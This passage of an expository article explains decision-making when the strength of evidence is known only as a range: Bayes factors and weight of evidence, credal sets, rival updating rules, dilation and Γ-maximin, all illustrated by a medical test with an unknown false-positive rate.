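# Decision rules for evidence of uncertain strength: Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and their rivals

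## Evidence whose strength is known only as a range

In standard decision theory, an agent who does not know how each option will turn out gives each relevant hypothesis a probability, revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Bayes' rule requires a number for how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and often nobody has that number. For example, a doctor may know that a test catches most cases of a disease without knowing how often it raises a false alarm.

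If the doctor can only place the strength of the evidence between two limits, the revised probability is also a range, and so, usually, is the expected utility of each option. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing between options given such ranges. Γ-maximin ("gamma-maximin") picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, and Γ-maximax picks the one whose highest expected utility is highest. Other rules mix the two, average over the range, minimise regret, or only eliminate some options. These rules can lead to different choices even with three options and a single test result.

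### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a hypothesis with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1/4 and a probability of 0.8 to odds of 4. Alan Turing stated Bayes' rule in terms of odds in a wartime paper on codebreaking, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (published in 2015), using an example whose facts Turing called "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". One man in five dies of heart failure. Of those who do, two in three die in bed; of the rest, one in four. Take 60 men. Twelve die of heart failure, eight of them in bed, and 48 die of something else, twelve of them in bed. If all we know of a man is that he died in bed, the odds that his heart failed are 8 to 12, or 2/3. The general rule is:

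posterior odds of H = prior odds of H × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The last ratio is the Bayes factor. In the example it equals (2/3)/(1/4) = 8/3, and it raises the odds from 1/4 to 2/3. A Bayes factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The factor does not depend on the prior, so two people with different priors can still agree on how strong the evidence is.

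Turing called the ratio the "factor", and I. J. Good, his main statistical assistant in 1941, later added Bayes's name. According to Good's *Weight of Evidence* (1985), Turing worked out the idea without mentioning Bayes, and replied "I suppose so" when Good pointed out that it was essentially an application of Bayes's theorem. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys had already published the formula in 1921. When each hypothesis fixes the probability of the evidence exactly, the Bayes factor is an ordinary likelihood ratio, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces to Johann Lambert in 1760.

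### Weight of evidence, in Good's sense and in Keynes's

Good defined the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the Bayes factor. He assumed that the weight depends only on the probabilities of the evidence under the hypothesis and under its negation, and that the posterior probability depends only on the weight and the prior. These assumptions imply that the weight is a function of the Bayes factor. If we also want weights to add up, that function must be the logarithm, apart from the choice of unit. The posterior log-odds then equal the prior log-odds plus the weight of evidence.

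Weights of evidence here are in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor. A Bayes factor of 2 is about 3 decibans, a factor of 4 is about 6, and a factor of 10 is exactly 10. Evidence against the hypothesis has negative weight. Good recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that the name comes from the town of Banbury, where a printer supplied the sheets on which the codebreakers entered their scores. Good thought that a deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can register.

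Turing extends the heart-failure example to show how weights of evidence add. Dying in bed contributes 4.3 decibans in favour of heart failure, a father who died of heart failure adds 3.8, and a bedroom on the ground floor adds 10, for a total of 18.1. Prior odds of 1/4 are about −6 decibans, so the final figure is about 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure. This sum is correct only if the three facts are independent both among men who die of heart failure and among men who do not. For facts that are not independent, *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003) gives the general rule that the weight of two pieces of evidence together is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first. Counting the same evidence a second time adds nothing, because evidence already taken into account has a Bayes factor of 1.

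The phrase "weight of evidence" has a second technical meaning. C. S. Peirce used it in 1878 for what Good came to regard as a special case of the logarithmic measure. But in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of the 1921 *Treatise on Probability*, John Maynard Keynes took the weight of an argument to be the amount of relevant evidence behind it, whichever side that evidence supports. *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* (Peden, 2018) illustrates this with Peirce's example of a bag of red and black beans. A sample of two beans, one of them red, and a sample of 1,000 beans, half of them red, both suggest that half the beans in the bag are red, but the larger sample has far more weight in Keynes's sense. Good objected to this usage, complaining that Keynes "puts all the weights in one scale". Two independent findings worth +6 and −6 decibans have a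 combined weight of zero for Good, whereas for a Keynesian both add weight. From here on, "weight" without qualification means Good's logarithm.

Keynes's notion of weight still matters for evidence of uncertain strength, because it raises the question of whether new evidence can leave an agent knowing less. Keynes thought that new evidence always adds weight, but Peden gives a counterexample. An urn holds 100 lottery tickets, ten of them blue, so the probability of drawing a blue one is 0.1. You then learn that the draw will come from the top of the urn, where the share of blue tickets is somewhere between 0.2 and 1. This information is relevant, but it leaves you without a precise probability. The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed measuring Keynes's weight by how narrow the probability range is, and Peden states the measure as one minus the width of the range. By that measure, the weight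 in the urn case drops from 1 to 0.2.

### Ambiguity about the prior and about the evidence

Ambiguity is uncertainty that an agent does not express as a single probability distribution. It can enter Bayes' rule through the prior or through the evidence model, which is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to each possible piece of evidence under each hypothesis. When the agent has a range of prior odds but knows the Bayes factor, the evidence moves both ends of the range by the same number of decibans. The range therefore keeps its width in log-odds, and enough evidence will move all of it past any threshold. When the agent knows the prior but not the Bayes factor, the evidence itself creates a range of posterior odds.

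Economists have studied this second kind of ambiguity under several names. *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (2024) is about information with more than one possible interpretation. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) contains a pure case, in which the prior is a known number, there are two possible signals, and either of two correlations between signals and states may be correct.

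Real diagnostic tests can have the same structure, as Ziegler (2020) shows in *Binary Classification Tests, Imperfect Standards, and Ambiguous Information*. Developers assess a new test, such as a rapid antigen test for COVID-19, by comparing it with an established one, such as PCR. But PCR misses some infections. When the rapid test is positive and the PCR test is negative, the rapid test may have raised a false alarm or caught an infection that PCR missed, and the comparison doesn't show which. It therefore leaves unknown both how common the infection is and how the new test's results line up with true infection. The US Food and Drug Administration assumes a prevalence of 5% when it calculates what test results imply, but no assumption about prevalence can establish how the new test's results line up with true infection.

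The effect can be large. Ziegler constructs hypothetical data for a rapid test that meets the World Health Organization's minimum standard (at least 80% of infections detected and at least 97% of healthy people cleared, judged against PCR). The range of probabilities for infection after either result contains the entire range from before the test if PCR's own sensitivity is at the low end of published estimates. Statisticians call this dilation. It is far from inevitable. Two real rapid tests that Ziegler examined were clearly informative, though less accurate procedures such as chest CT scans may not be.

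"The patient is healthy" is what statisticians call a composite hypothesis, because it is compatible with many false-alarm rates. A Bayesian can always get a definite Bayes factor by putting a probability on each rate and averaging. An agent who has grounds for those probabilities faces no ambiguity, but an agent may lack such grounds. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise probabilities, held that an agent may decline to name a number out of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one.

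Good objected to ranges for a different reason. Good accepted that most probabilities are imprecise, but argued in the 2003 paper that the ends of an interval are themselves vague and surely less plausible than its middle. Good therefore preferred to spread a bell curve over the possible weights of evidence and let the user set its shape by judging the quartiles. This suits a juror who has a rough sense of how good a witness is, but it is harder to defend for an agent who has been told only the two limits, since they give no reason to favour the middle.

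### Credal sets and lower and upper expectations

The usual way to represent ambiguity is with a set of probability distributions, all of which the agent treats as possible. Levi called this a credal set, and statisticians often write it as Γ, which gives Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax their names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions and which as a whole represents the agent's state of belief. In the simplest approach, each member updates separately on new evidence by Bayes' rule.

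Authors differ on whether the set must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) uses "credal set" only for sets that are convex and closed (containing their own boundary), while *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) treats convexity as a common assumption rather than part of the definition. Levi required convexity, arguing that an agent torn between two distributions should not rule out the compromises between them.

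Each distribution in the set gives an option an expected utility. The smallest of these values is the option's lower expectation and the largest is its upper expectation:

lower expectation of a = min over p in Γ of E_p[u(a)]

upper expectation of a = max over p in Γ of E_p[u(a)]

Here E_p[u(a)] is the expected utility of option a under distribution p. Adding weighted averages of distributions to the set does not change an option's lowest or highest expected utility, because the expectation under an average of two distributions lies between the expectations under each. These two figures do not indicate which distribution produces which value, and two options may reach their highest values under quite different members of the set.

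### A medical test with an unknown false-positive rate

The numbers in this example are invented, and the range is wide so that the arithmetic gives round numbers. A patient has a disease, H, with prior probability 0.2 (prior odds of 1/4). A yes/no test comes out "yes" with probability 0.8 if the patient has the disease, and with probability f, the false-positive rate, if the patient does not. The doctor knows only that f is between 0.05 and 0.8. The prior is precise, and all of the ambiguity is in the evidence model.

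The Bayes factor of a "yes" is 0.8/f, and that of a "no" is 0.2/(1 − f). Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds, and odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o).

| | If f = 0.05 | If f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor of "yes" | 0.8/0.05 = 16 (12 decibans) | 0.8/0.8 = 1 (0 decibans) |
| Odds of H after "yes" | 1/4 × 16 = 4 | 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 |
| Probability of H after "yes" | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0.2 |
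| Bayes factor of "no" | 0.2/0.95 = 4/19 (−6.8 decibans) | 0.2/0.2 = 1 (0 decibans) |
| Odds of H after "no" | 1/4 × 4/19 = 1/19 | 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 |
| Probability of H after "no" | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.2 |

Values of f in between give every probability in between. Good recommends checking such sums with Turing's theorem that the Bayes factor in favour of a false hypothesis averages 1. If the patient is healthy, the average here is f × 0.8/f + (1 − f) × 0.2/(1 − f) = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, whatever f is.

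The weight of a "yes" is thus between 0 and 12 decibans, which turns a precise probability of 0.2 into a range from 0.2 to 0.8. A "no" also produces a range, from 0.05 to 0.2. Either result leaves the doctor's probability less precise than before, so this test is a mild case of dilation. Repeating the test may not help. If a second run is independent of the first for any given f, and both come out "yes", their combined weight is between 0 and 24 decibans.

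The doctor has three options. Full treatment has utility 10 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Waiting has utility 1 if the patient has the disease and 6 if not. A mild treatment has utility 3 either way. If p is the probability of H, the expected utility of full treatment is 10p, that of waiting is p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 5p, and that of mild treatment is 3.

| Option | Utility if H | Utility if not H | Expected utility at p = 0.2 | Expected utility at p = 0.8 | Range after "yes" |
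|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 to 8 |
| Wait | 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Mild treatment | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | exactly 3 |

Before the test, p is 0.2 and waiting is best, with an expected utility of 5 against 3 and 2 for the other options. Waiting is still best after a "no", when its expected utility is between 5 and 5.75 and that of treating is between 0.5 and 2. The choice is hard only after a "yes", because the doctor's information allows f to be above or below 0.3. Treating is better than waiting if f is below 0.3, which puts p above 0.4, and worse if f is above 0.3.

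Mild treatment is never the best option at any value of p, because either treating or waiting always has an expected utility of at least 4. Yet its lower expectation is 3, compared with 2 for each of the others. When the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld asked what to do with a weight of evidence, Good answered that you add it to the prior log-odds, then combine the resulting odds with utilities to reach a decision. With a weight of 0 to 12 decibans, that procedure gives a range of expected utilities for each of the three options, but no decision. Which option should the doctor choose after a "yes", and by what rule?

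## Updating on evidence when several models of it are possible

After a "yes", the doctor gets a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for the probability of disease by applying Bayes' rule to every false-positive rate the doctor considers possible. Some statisticians and economists would first drop the rates that fit the result badly. Doing so can be enough to settle the decision. Under maximum-likelihood updating, for example, a "yes" leaves the probability of disease at exactly 0.2, and waiting is then clearly best.

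### Updating every model

Lin and Payró (2024), in *Updating Under Imprecise Information*, describe a policy-maker who reads that a study found a new safety measure reduces accidents, but does not know how good the study's data were. The finding supports the measure if the data were sound, but if the sample was too small, a positive finding was as likely as a negative one and is not evidence either way. Each possible quality of the data corresponds to a different model of the evidence.

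In what economists call full Bayesian updating, the agent applies Bayes' rule to every combination of prior and evidence model and keeps all the resulting posteriors.

The doctor has only one prior, so only the false-positive rate f varies. Of all patients, a fraction 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 have the disease and test "yes", and a fraction 0.8f are healthy and test "yes", so the probability of a "yes" is 0.16 + 0.8f. The table gives this probability and the posteriors for three values of f.

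| False-positive rate f | Probability of a "yes" | Probability of H after "yes" | Probability of H after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.067 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In every row, the prior is the average of the two posteriors, weighted by how probable each result is. For f = 0.3, the average is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.067 = 0.2. Probability theorists call this the martingale property. It means that an agent cannot expect evidence to raise or lower its probability on average.

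The property holds within each row but may fail if we mix rows. A value of 0.8 after a "yes" requires f = 0.05, while 0.2 after a "no" requires f = 0.8, so no single rate gives both. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, warn against assuming that any value in one range can go with any value in the other.

Gong and Meng use the averaging within models to prove that, under full updating, at least one possible result must leave the lower limit of a probability range unchanged or reduce it. For the distribution that gives the hypothesis its lowest prior probability, that prior is an average of the distribution's posteriors, so at least one of them must be as low or lower. The same argument shows that at least one possible result must leave the upper limit unchanged or raise it.

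However, a drawback of full updating is its wide ranges, which always contain those of the two rival rules that Gong and Meng study. An agent whose probability range starts as 0 to 1 also keeps that range after any single piece of evidence, however strong. The doctor avoids this second problem by having a known prior.

### Keeping only the models that best predicted the evidence

Under maximum-likelihood updating, the agent keeps only the models that gave the observed result the highest probability, then applies Bayes' rule. After a "yes", the doctor keeps f = 0.8, which gave that result a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.2 under f = 0.05. This leaves a single posterior of 0.2. After a "no", the doctor keeps f = 0.05, and the posterior is 0.05.

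So the doctor knows before testing anyone that the probability of disease will either stay at 0.2 or fall to 0.05. A weighted average of 0.2 and 0.05 equals the prior of 0.2 only if a "no" is impossible, but every false-positive rate in the doctor's range gives a "no" a probability of at least 0.2. The averaging property fails because the doctor uses one false-positive rate after a "yes" and a different one after a "no".

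The failure can lose the doctor money if the doctor treats probabilities as fair prices for bets. Suppose the doctor pays 0.2 for a ticket worth 1 if the patient has the disease, and resells it after the test. The resale price is 0.2 after a "yes" and 0.05 after a "no", so the doctor either breaks even or loses 0.15.

An old puzzle about three prisoners shows a worse failure. One of the prisoners A, B and C, picked at random, will be paroled, and the other two will die. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. If A will be paroled, the guard can name either B or C, and A does not know which the guard would prefer. Let d be the probability that the guard would name B in that case. If the guard names B, A's probability of living is d/(1 + d), which lies between 0 and 1/2. If the guard is impartial, d = 1/2 and the probability stays at 1/3.

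Under maximum-likelihood updating, A assumes d = 1 on hearing "B" and d = 0 on hearing "C", so either name raises A's probability of living from 1/3 to 1/2. Gong and Meng reach the same figures with Dempster's rule, a method from the theory of belief functions that agrees with maximum likelihood here. They also examine the Geometric rule, which reverses these assumptions, so that A's probability falls to 0 whichever name the guard gives. Under each of these rules, what A assumes about the guard on hearing "B" contradicts what A would assume on hearing "C".

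Statisticians call this sure loss. A would sell a ticket that pays 1 if he lives for 1/3 before asking the guard, then buy it back for 1/2 afterwards, losing 1/6 whichever name the guard gives. Full updating gives A a probability of living between 0 and 1/2 after either answer. This range is imprecise, but it protects A from sure loss, and Gong and Meng report that it is the most widely accepted solution to the puzzle.

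### Rules between the two extremes

An agent might want to discard models that predicted the evidence very badly without trusting only the one that predicted it best. Under Xiaoyu Cheng's rule in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, the agent mixes each distribution in the set with each of the best predictors, giving the best predictors a weight λ between 0 and 1, and applies Bayes' rule to the mixtures. A weight of 0 gives full updating and a weight of 1 gives maximum likelihood updating.

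Cheng illustrates this with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and reports that it is not yellow. Under full updating, the probability that it is red lies between 1/3 and 1. Under maximum likelihood, the agent concludes that the urn contains no yellow balls, so the probability is 1/3. With λ = 1/2, the agent infers that at least 30 balls are black, so the probability lies between 1/3 and 1/2.

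In the medical test with λ = 1/2, Cheng's rule keeps false-positive rates from 0.425 to 0.8 after a "yes", which puts the probability of disease between 0.2 and 0.32. After a "no", it keeps rates from 0.05 to 0.425, which puts the probability between 0.05 and 0.08. The rule keeps the rate 0.425 after both results, so under at least one model the prior probability of disease is still a weighted average of one value from each range. With any larger λ, it keeps no rate after both results.

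In *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, Kovach (2015) proposes a threshold instead. The agent keeps every model under which the evidence was at least ρ times as likely as under the best model, for some fraction ρ. An agent who keeps one model therefore also keeps every model that predicted the evidence better, which is not always true under Cheng's rule. If ρ is 1/2, the doctor keeps rates of 0.3 and above after a "yes", which gives a range of 0.2 to 0.4.

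A threshold above 1/2 in Kovach's rule, or a weight above 1/3 in Cheng's, removes every rate below 0.3. These include all the rates at which treating is better than waiting, so the doctor would wait. That decision depends on the threshold or weight, which comes from neither the test nor the prior. Results in economics can also depend on this number. Cheng re-examined a published scheme in which a sender gains by sending ambiguous messages to a receiver who updates every model. If the receiver moves even slightly towards maximum likelihood, the scheme does worse than the best unambiguous one.

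Discarding models also makes the order of the evidence matter. Kovach shows that early evidence can have a lasting effect on belief, because it may lead the agent to drop a model that later evidence would have supported. Within Kovach's family of rules, only full updating always avoids this dependence on order.

The test example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the doctor runs the test twice on the same patient, with the same unknown f, and gets one "yes" and one "no".

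- If the "yes" comes first, maximum likelihood leaves only f = 0.8. Neither result then carries any weight, and the probability stays at 0.2.
- If the "no" comes first, only f = 0.05 is left. The probability falls to 0.05 and then rises to about 0.46.
- If the doctor considers both results together, the best predictor is f = 0.5, and the probability is about 0.14.

Full updating gives a range of about 0.14 to 0.46 in every case.

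Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity Aversion under Maximum Likelihood Updating*, raises a different objection. Two urns each hold a black ball, a white ball and a third ball that may be either colour. In the first urn, a fair coin decided the third ball's colour. The agent has no information about the third ball's colour in the second urn, and allows every probability from 0 to 1 that it is black. An agent who judges bets by their lowest expected value will at first prefer to bet on drawing black from the first urn, because the chance there is 1/2, while in the second urn it could be as low as 1/3.

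The agent then sees one black ball drawn from each urn and replaced. In the first urn, the probability that the third ball is black rises to 2/3, so the next draw is black with probability 5/9. For the second urn, Heyen applies a threshold rule with ρ = 4/5. The agent drops the less favourable priors, which leaves a probability of at least 3/4 that the third ball is black and at least 7/12 that the next draw is black. The agent now prefers the second urn, about which less is known, although both urns gave the same evidence. Strict maximum likelihood leads to the same preference. Both rules discard many priors after a single draw, which is very little evidence for doing so.

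### When every result widens the range

Full updating avoids these problems, but it allows dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* works through the standard example, from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice. Each toss on its own has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but the second may depend on the first, and you know nothing about how the two are related.

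The probability that both tosses land heads can be anything from 0 (they always differ) to 1/2 (they always match). Suppose you learn that the second toss landed heads. The probability that the first did too is the probability of two heads divided by 1/2, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Learning that the second toss landed tails has the same effect. You began with a probability of exactly 1/2 for the first toss, and either result leaves you with no information about it.

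This happens because the Bayes factor for heads on the first toss, given heads on the second, can be anything from zero to infinity. If the tosses tend to match, it is above 1, so heads on the second is evidence for heads on the first. If they tend to differ, it is below 1. You have therefore learned something without knowing whether it supports heads or tails on the first.

A Bayes factor above 1 raises the probability of a hypothesis, and one below 1 lowers it. If the prior is precise, the range of posteriors can therefore extend past it in both directions only if the range of Bayes factors lies on both sides of 1. In any model of a yes/no test where "yes" supports the hypothesis, "no" counts against it. So if "yes" supports the hypothesis in some models and counts against it in others, the same is true of "no", and either result widens the range. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman proved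 a more general theorem in 1993, which Pedersen and Wheeler restate. Whenever dilation occurs, the lowest posteriors come from distributions in which the evidence and the hypothesis are negatively correlated, and the highest from distributions in which they are positively correlated. Dilation therefore cannot occur if the agent knows that the two are independent.

In the medical test, the Bayes factor of a "yes" touches 1 without going below it, so the prior of 0.2 is an end point of both posterior ranges. Pedersen and Wheeler would call this near dilation. Small changes to the limits on f make a large difference:

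| Range of f | Bayes factor of "yes" | Probability of H after "yes" | Probability of H after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.4 | 2 to 16 | 0.33 to 0.8 | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 0.05 to 0.8 | 1 to 16 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| 0.05 to 0.9 | 0.89 to 16 | 0.18 to 0.8 | 0.05 to 0.33 |

In the first row, the doctor still ends up with a range, but it lies wholly above 0.2 after a "yes" and wholly below 0.2 after a "no", so the test is clearly informative. In the last row, the test may be more likely to give a "yes" for healthy people than for sick ones, and the dilation is complete.

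Gong and Meng think that whether dilation counts against full updating depends on what the range is for. If it is an estimate of some true probability, an experiment that is certain to widen it defeats the purpose. If its ends are the prices at which the agent will bet, a wider range only means that the agent declines more bets, though dilation can still harm someone who has to choose after the evidence arrives. Sure loss, by contrast, is unacceptable for betting prices but harmless for some kinds of estimate. Eva and Stern argue in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a much broader class of theories also allows rational agents to lose opinions as they gain evidence, so dilation is not just a product of imprecise probabilities.

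### Using the highest likelihood under each hypothesis

Tang (2020), in *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, offers a rule that rules out dilation when the prior is precise. Instead of choosing the model that best predicts the evidence overall, the agent finds the highest probability that any model gives the evidence under each hypothesis separately. With two hypotheses, the rule is:

posterior odds of H = prior odds of H × max P(E | H) / max P(E | not H)

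Tang calls this rule conditional maximum likelihood. It always gives a single posterior. In Tang's example, someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. You then receive the message "tails", which is true if the ball was red and false if it was blue. Under full updating, the probability of tails ranges from 0 to 1. Maximum likelihood doesn't narrow this range, because the message has a probability of 1/2 under every mix of balls. Tang's rule instead takes the highest probability the message could have given each result of the toss. This is 1 if the coin landed tails (when all the balls are red) and 1 if it landed heads (when all the balls are blue). The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and the probability of tails stays at 1/2.

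This agrees with the common view that a message of unknown reliability should be ignored, but the calculation assumes that all the balls are red in one place and all blue in another. In the medical test, where only the false-positive rate is uncertain, Tang's rule gives the same posteriors as maximum likelihood, 0.2 and 0.05, so the averaging property fails there too.

Tang's rule can even produce a posterior that none of the models gives. In one of Tang's examples, there are three equally probable states and two evidence models. After a certain signal, both models give the first state a probability of 4/9, but Tang's rule gives it 1/3. Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the first state is true. Its expected payoff exceeds its price under both models and under every average of them, but an agent who follows Tang's rule will refuse it.

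Lin and Payró propose an axiom that forbids this. It says that an agent should prefer an uncertain option to a sure one if the uncertain option would be better under every evidence model. For agents who judge options by their lowest expected utility, they prove that the axiom holds exactly when every posterior in the agent's set is a Bayesian posterior from some prior and model, or an average of such posteriors. Full updating and maximum likelihood both satisfy this condition. But the condition still lets an agent use a different model after each signal, so it does not restore the averaging property.

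### Adding up several uncertain weights

Evidence often arrives in several pieces, each of uncertain strength. Suppose four items each have a weight of 3 to 9 decibans in favour of a hypothesis (a Bayes factor of about 2 to 8). Suppose also that the items are independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, so that their weights add. The total weight is then between 12 and 36 decibans. With the doctor's prior odds of 1/4, the probability of the hypothesis would be between 0.8 and 0.999.

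Good preferred a bell curve, or normal distribution, to an interval. A normal distribution suits weights of evidence better than probabilities or odds, because weights can take any positive or negative value. If the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the distribution, are 3 and 9 decibans, the mean is 6 decibans and the standard deviation is about 4.45.

The sum of independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is the sum of the means, here 24, and its variance is the sum of the variances, so the standard deviation is about 8.9. The quartiles of the total are therefore 18 and 30 decibans. This range is half as wide as the interval from 12 to 36 because errors in different directions partly cancel.

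The two ranges mean different things. An agent who adds intervals treats 3 and 9 as limits, so the total cannot fall outside 12 to 36. In Good's model they are quartiles, so each weight has an even chance of lying outside them, and the total has about an 18% chance of lying outside 12 to 36. An agent who knows the limits would be wrong to enter them as quartiles.

Adding intervals works whether or not the errors in the four weights are related, because it allows for all four weights being at their lowest or highest together. The quartiles of 18 and 30 depend on the errors being independent. Judging each item given the earlier ones, as Good requires for dependent evidence, does not guarantee independent errors, because a juror who trusts witnesses too readily may overrate all four items.

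If the errors are correlated, the quartiles move apart. The table shows what happens as items accumulate, each with a weight of "3 to 9".

| Number of items | Sum of intervals | Quartiles, independent errors | Quartiles, correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 to 36 | 18 to 30 | 16 to 32 |
| 16 | 48 to 144 | 84 to 108 | 70 to 122 |
| 100 | 300 to 900 | 570 to 630 | 448 to 752 |

If the errors are independent, the distance between the quartiles grows only with the square root of the number of items. With 100 items, a correlation of 0.25 between each pair of errors is enough to make that distance five times as large. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the quartiles equal the ends of the summed interval.

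When the doctor repeats the test, the errors are perfectly correlated because the same unknown f affects every run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic, repetition will still very probably settle the matter eventually if all the models agree on which hypothesis any given sequence of results favours, and on whether it favours that hypothesis strongly or hardly at all.

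The doctor's models do not meet this condition. Suppose a healthy patient takes the test 100 times, the runs are independent given f, and 40 of them say "yes". If f is 0.4, the results weigh about 166 decibans against disease. If f is 0.05, they weigh about 76 decibans in favour, because 40 false alarms in 100 would be even less likely than 60 missed cases. Under full updating, the doctor's range therefore runs from almost 0 to almost 1, and further testing at this rate would widen it.

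This is the best case for discarding models. The rate f = 0.4 made these results about 10^17 times as probable as f = 0.05 did, and a doctor who drops f = 0.05 will correctly conclude that the patient is healthy. After a single "yes", f = 0.8 had made the result only four times as probable as f = 0.05 did, a difference of 6 decibans. A threshold such as Kovach's can separate the two situations if it is low enough. With ρ = 1/1000, the doctor keeps every rate after one result and drops f = 0.05 after the hundred.

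## Choosing by the worst case: Γ-maximin

After a "yes", the doctor's expected utility is 2 to 8 for treating, 2 to 5 for waiting, and exactly 3 for the mild treatment. Γ-maximin ranks the options by their lowest expected utility, so it picks the mild treatment, even though that is not the best option at any single false-positive rate.

The same thing happens in an example from Troffaes (2007), *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7, and an agent must choose one of six bets. Γ-maximin picks a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, although at every probability in that range some other bet has a higher expected payoff. One rival pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, so its expected payoff lies between 2.28 and 2.7. It loses because 2.28 is slightly less than 2.35, and how far its range extends above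 2.35 makes no difference.

### Finding the lower expectations

Formally, Γ-maximin picks an option that achieves

max over a of min over p in Γ of E_p[u(a)]

When outcomes are losses, the rule picks the option whose highest expected loss is lowest. Statisticians call this version Γ-minimax. *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information* (Utkin and Augustin, 2005) lists several other names for the rule, including maxmin expected utility, MaxEMin and maximinity.

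To apply the rule, we find each option's lower expectation and choose the option with the highest one. If there are finitely many states and the agent's information consists of limits on probabilities or averages, finding a lower expectation is a linear programme in which we minimise a weighted sum of the probabilities subject to linear inequalities. The minimum is always reached at a corner of the credal set (an extreme point), so we only need to check the corners. The doctor's set has only two, p = 0.2 and p = 0.8.

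Utkin and Augustin give an example with three states. An expert judges that the average of the state numbers is at most 2 and that state 3 has a probability of at most 0.3. These limits leave a credal set with four corners. The table shows the expected utility of two actions at each corner.

| Probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 | Action 1 (utilities 6, 3, 1) | Action 2 (utilities 2, 7, 4) |
|---|---|---|
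| 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.7, 0, 0.3 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

The lower expectation is 3 for action 1 and 2 for action 2, so Γ-maximin picks action 1.

Checking corners becomes impractical in large problems. With m states there may be as many as m! corners, which is more than 3.6 million for ten states. Utkin and Augustin avoid listing them by solving the dual programme, which works directly from the limits the agent has stated. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2021) modifies the standard method, which solves one linear programme per option, by adding better starting points and tests that let the method stop early. In simulations, the modified method was faster unless the agent had stated many more limits than there were options and outcomes.

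### The worst weight of evidence depends on the option

Γ-maximin judges each option by its lowest expected utility, so it can differ from assuming that the evidence is weak. In the medical test, assuming weak evidence would mean treating the test as worthless, with a false-positive rate of 0.8. The doctor would then wait, expecting a utility of 5.

But a worthless test is the worst case only for treating, because treating works out well if the patient has the disease. Waiting works out well mainly if the patient is healthy, so its worst case is a strong test, with a weight of 12 decibans and a probability of disease of 0.8. A doctor who waits on the assumption that the test is worthless is therefore taking a risk, because waiting has an expected utility of only 2 if the test is strong.

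| Option | Worst false-positive rate after "yes" | Weight of the "yes" at that rate | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.8 | 0 decibans | 2 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 12 decibans | 2 |
| Mild treatment | any | any | 3 |

After a "no", the worst cases swap, so the strong test is now the worst case for treating and the worthless test is the worst case for waiting. Waiting is the best option at every rate in the range, so Γ-maximin picks it.

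When several items of evidence are uncertain, the worst case can combine weak readings of some with strong readings of others. Suppose one item weighs 3 to 9 decibans in favour of disease and another weighs 3 to 9 decibans against it. The worst case for treating is that the evidence for disease is weak and the evidence against it is strong, a total of −6 decibans. The worst case for waiting is the reverse, a total of +6, so no single reading of the evidence is conservative for both options.

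### From complete ignorance to a known probability

Γ-maximin includes two older rules as special cases. If the credal set has one member, an option's lower expectation is its expected utility, so the agent maximises expected utility. If the set contains every distribution, the worst distribution for an option puts all its probability on that option's worst state. Γ-maximin then agrees with the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome.

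The table shows how the doctor's choice changes between these extremes. The bottom row also drops the known prior, so p can be anything from 0 to 1.

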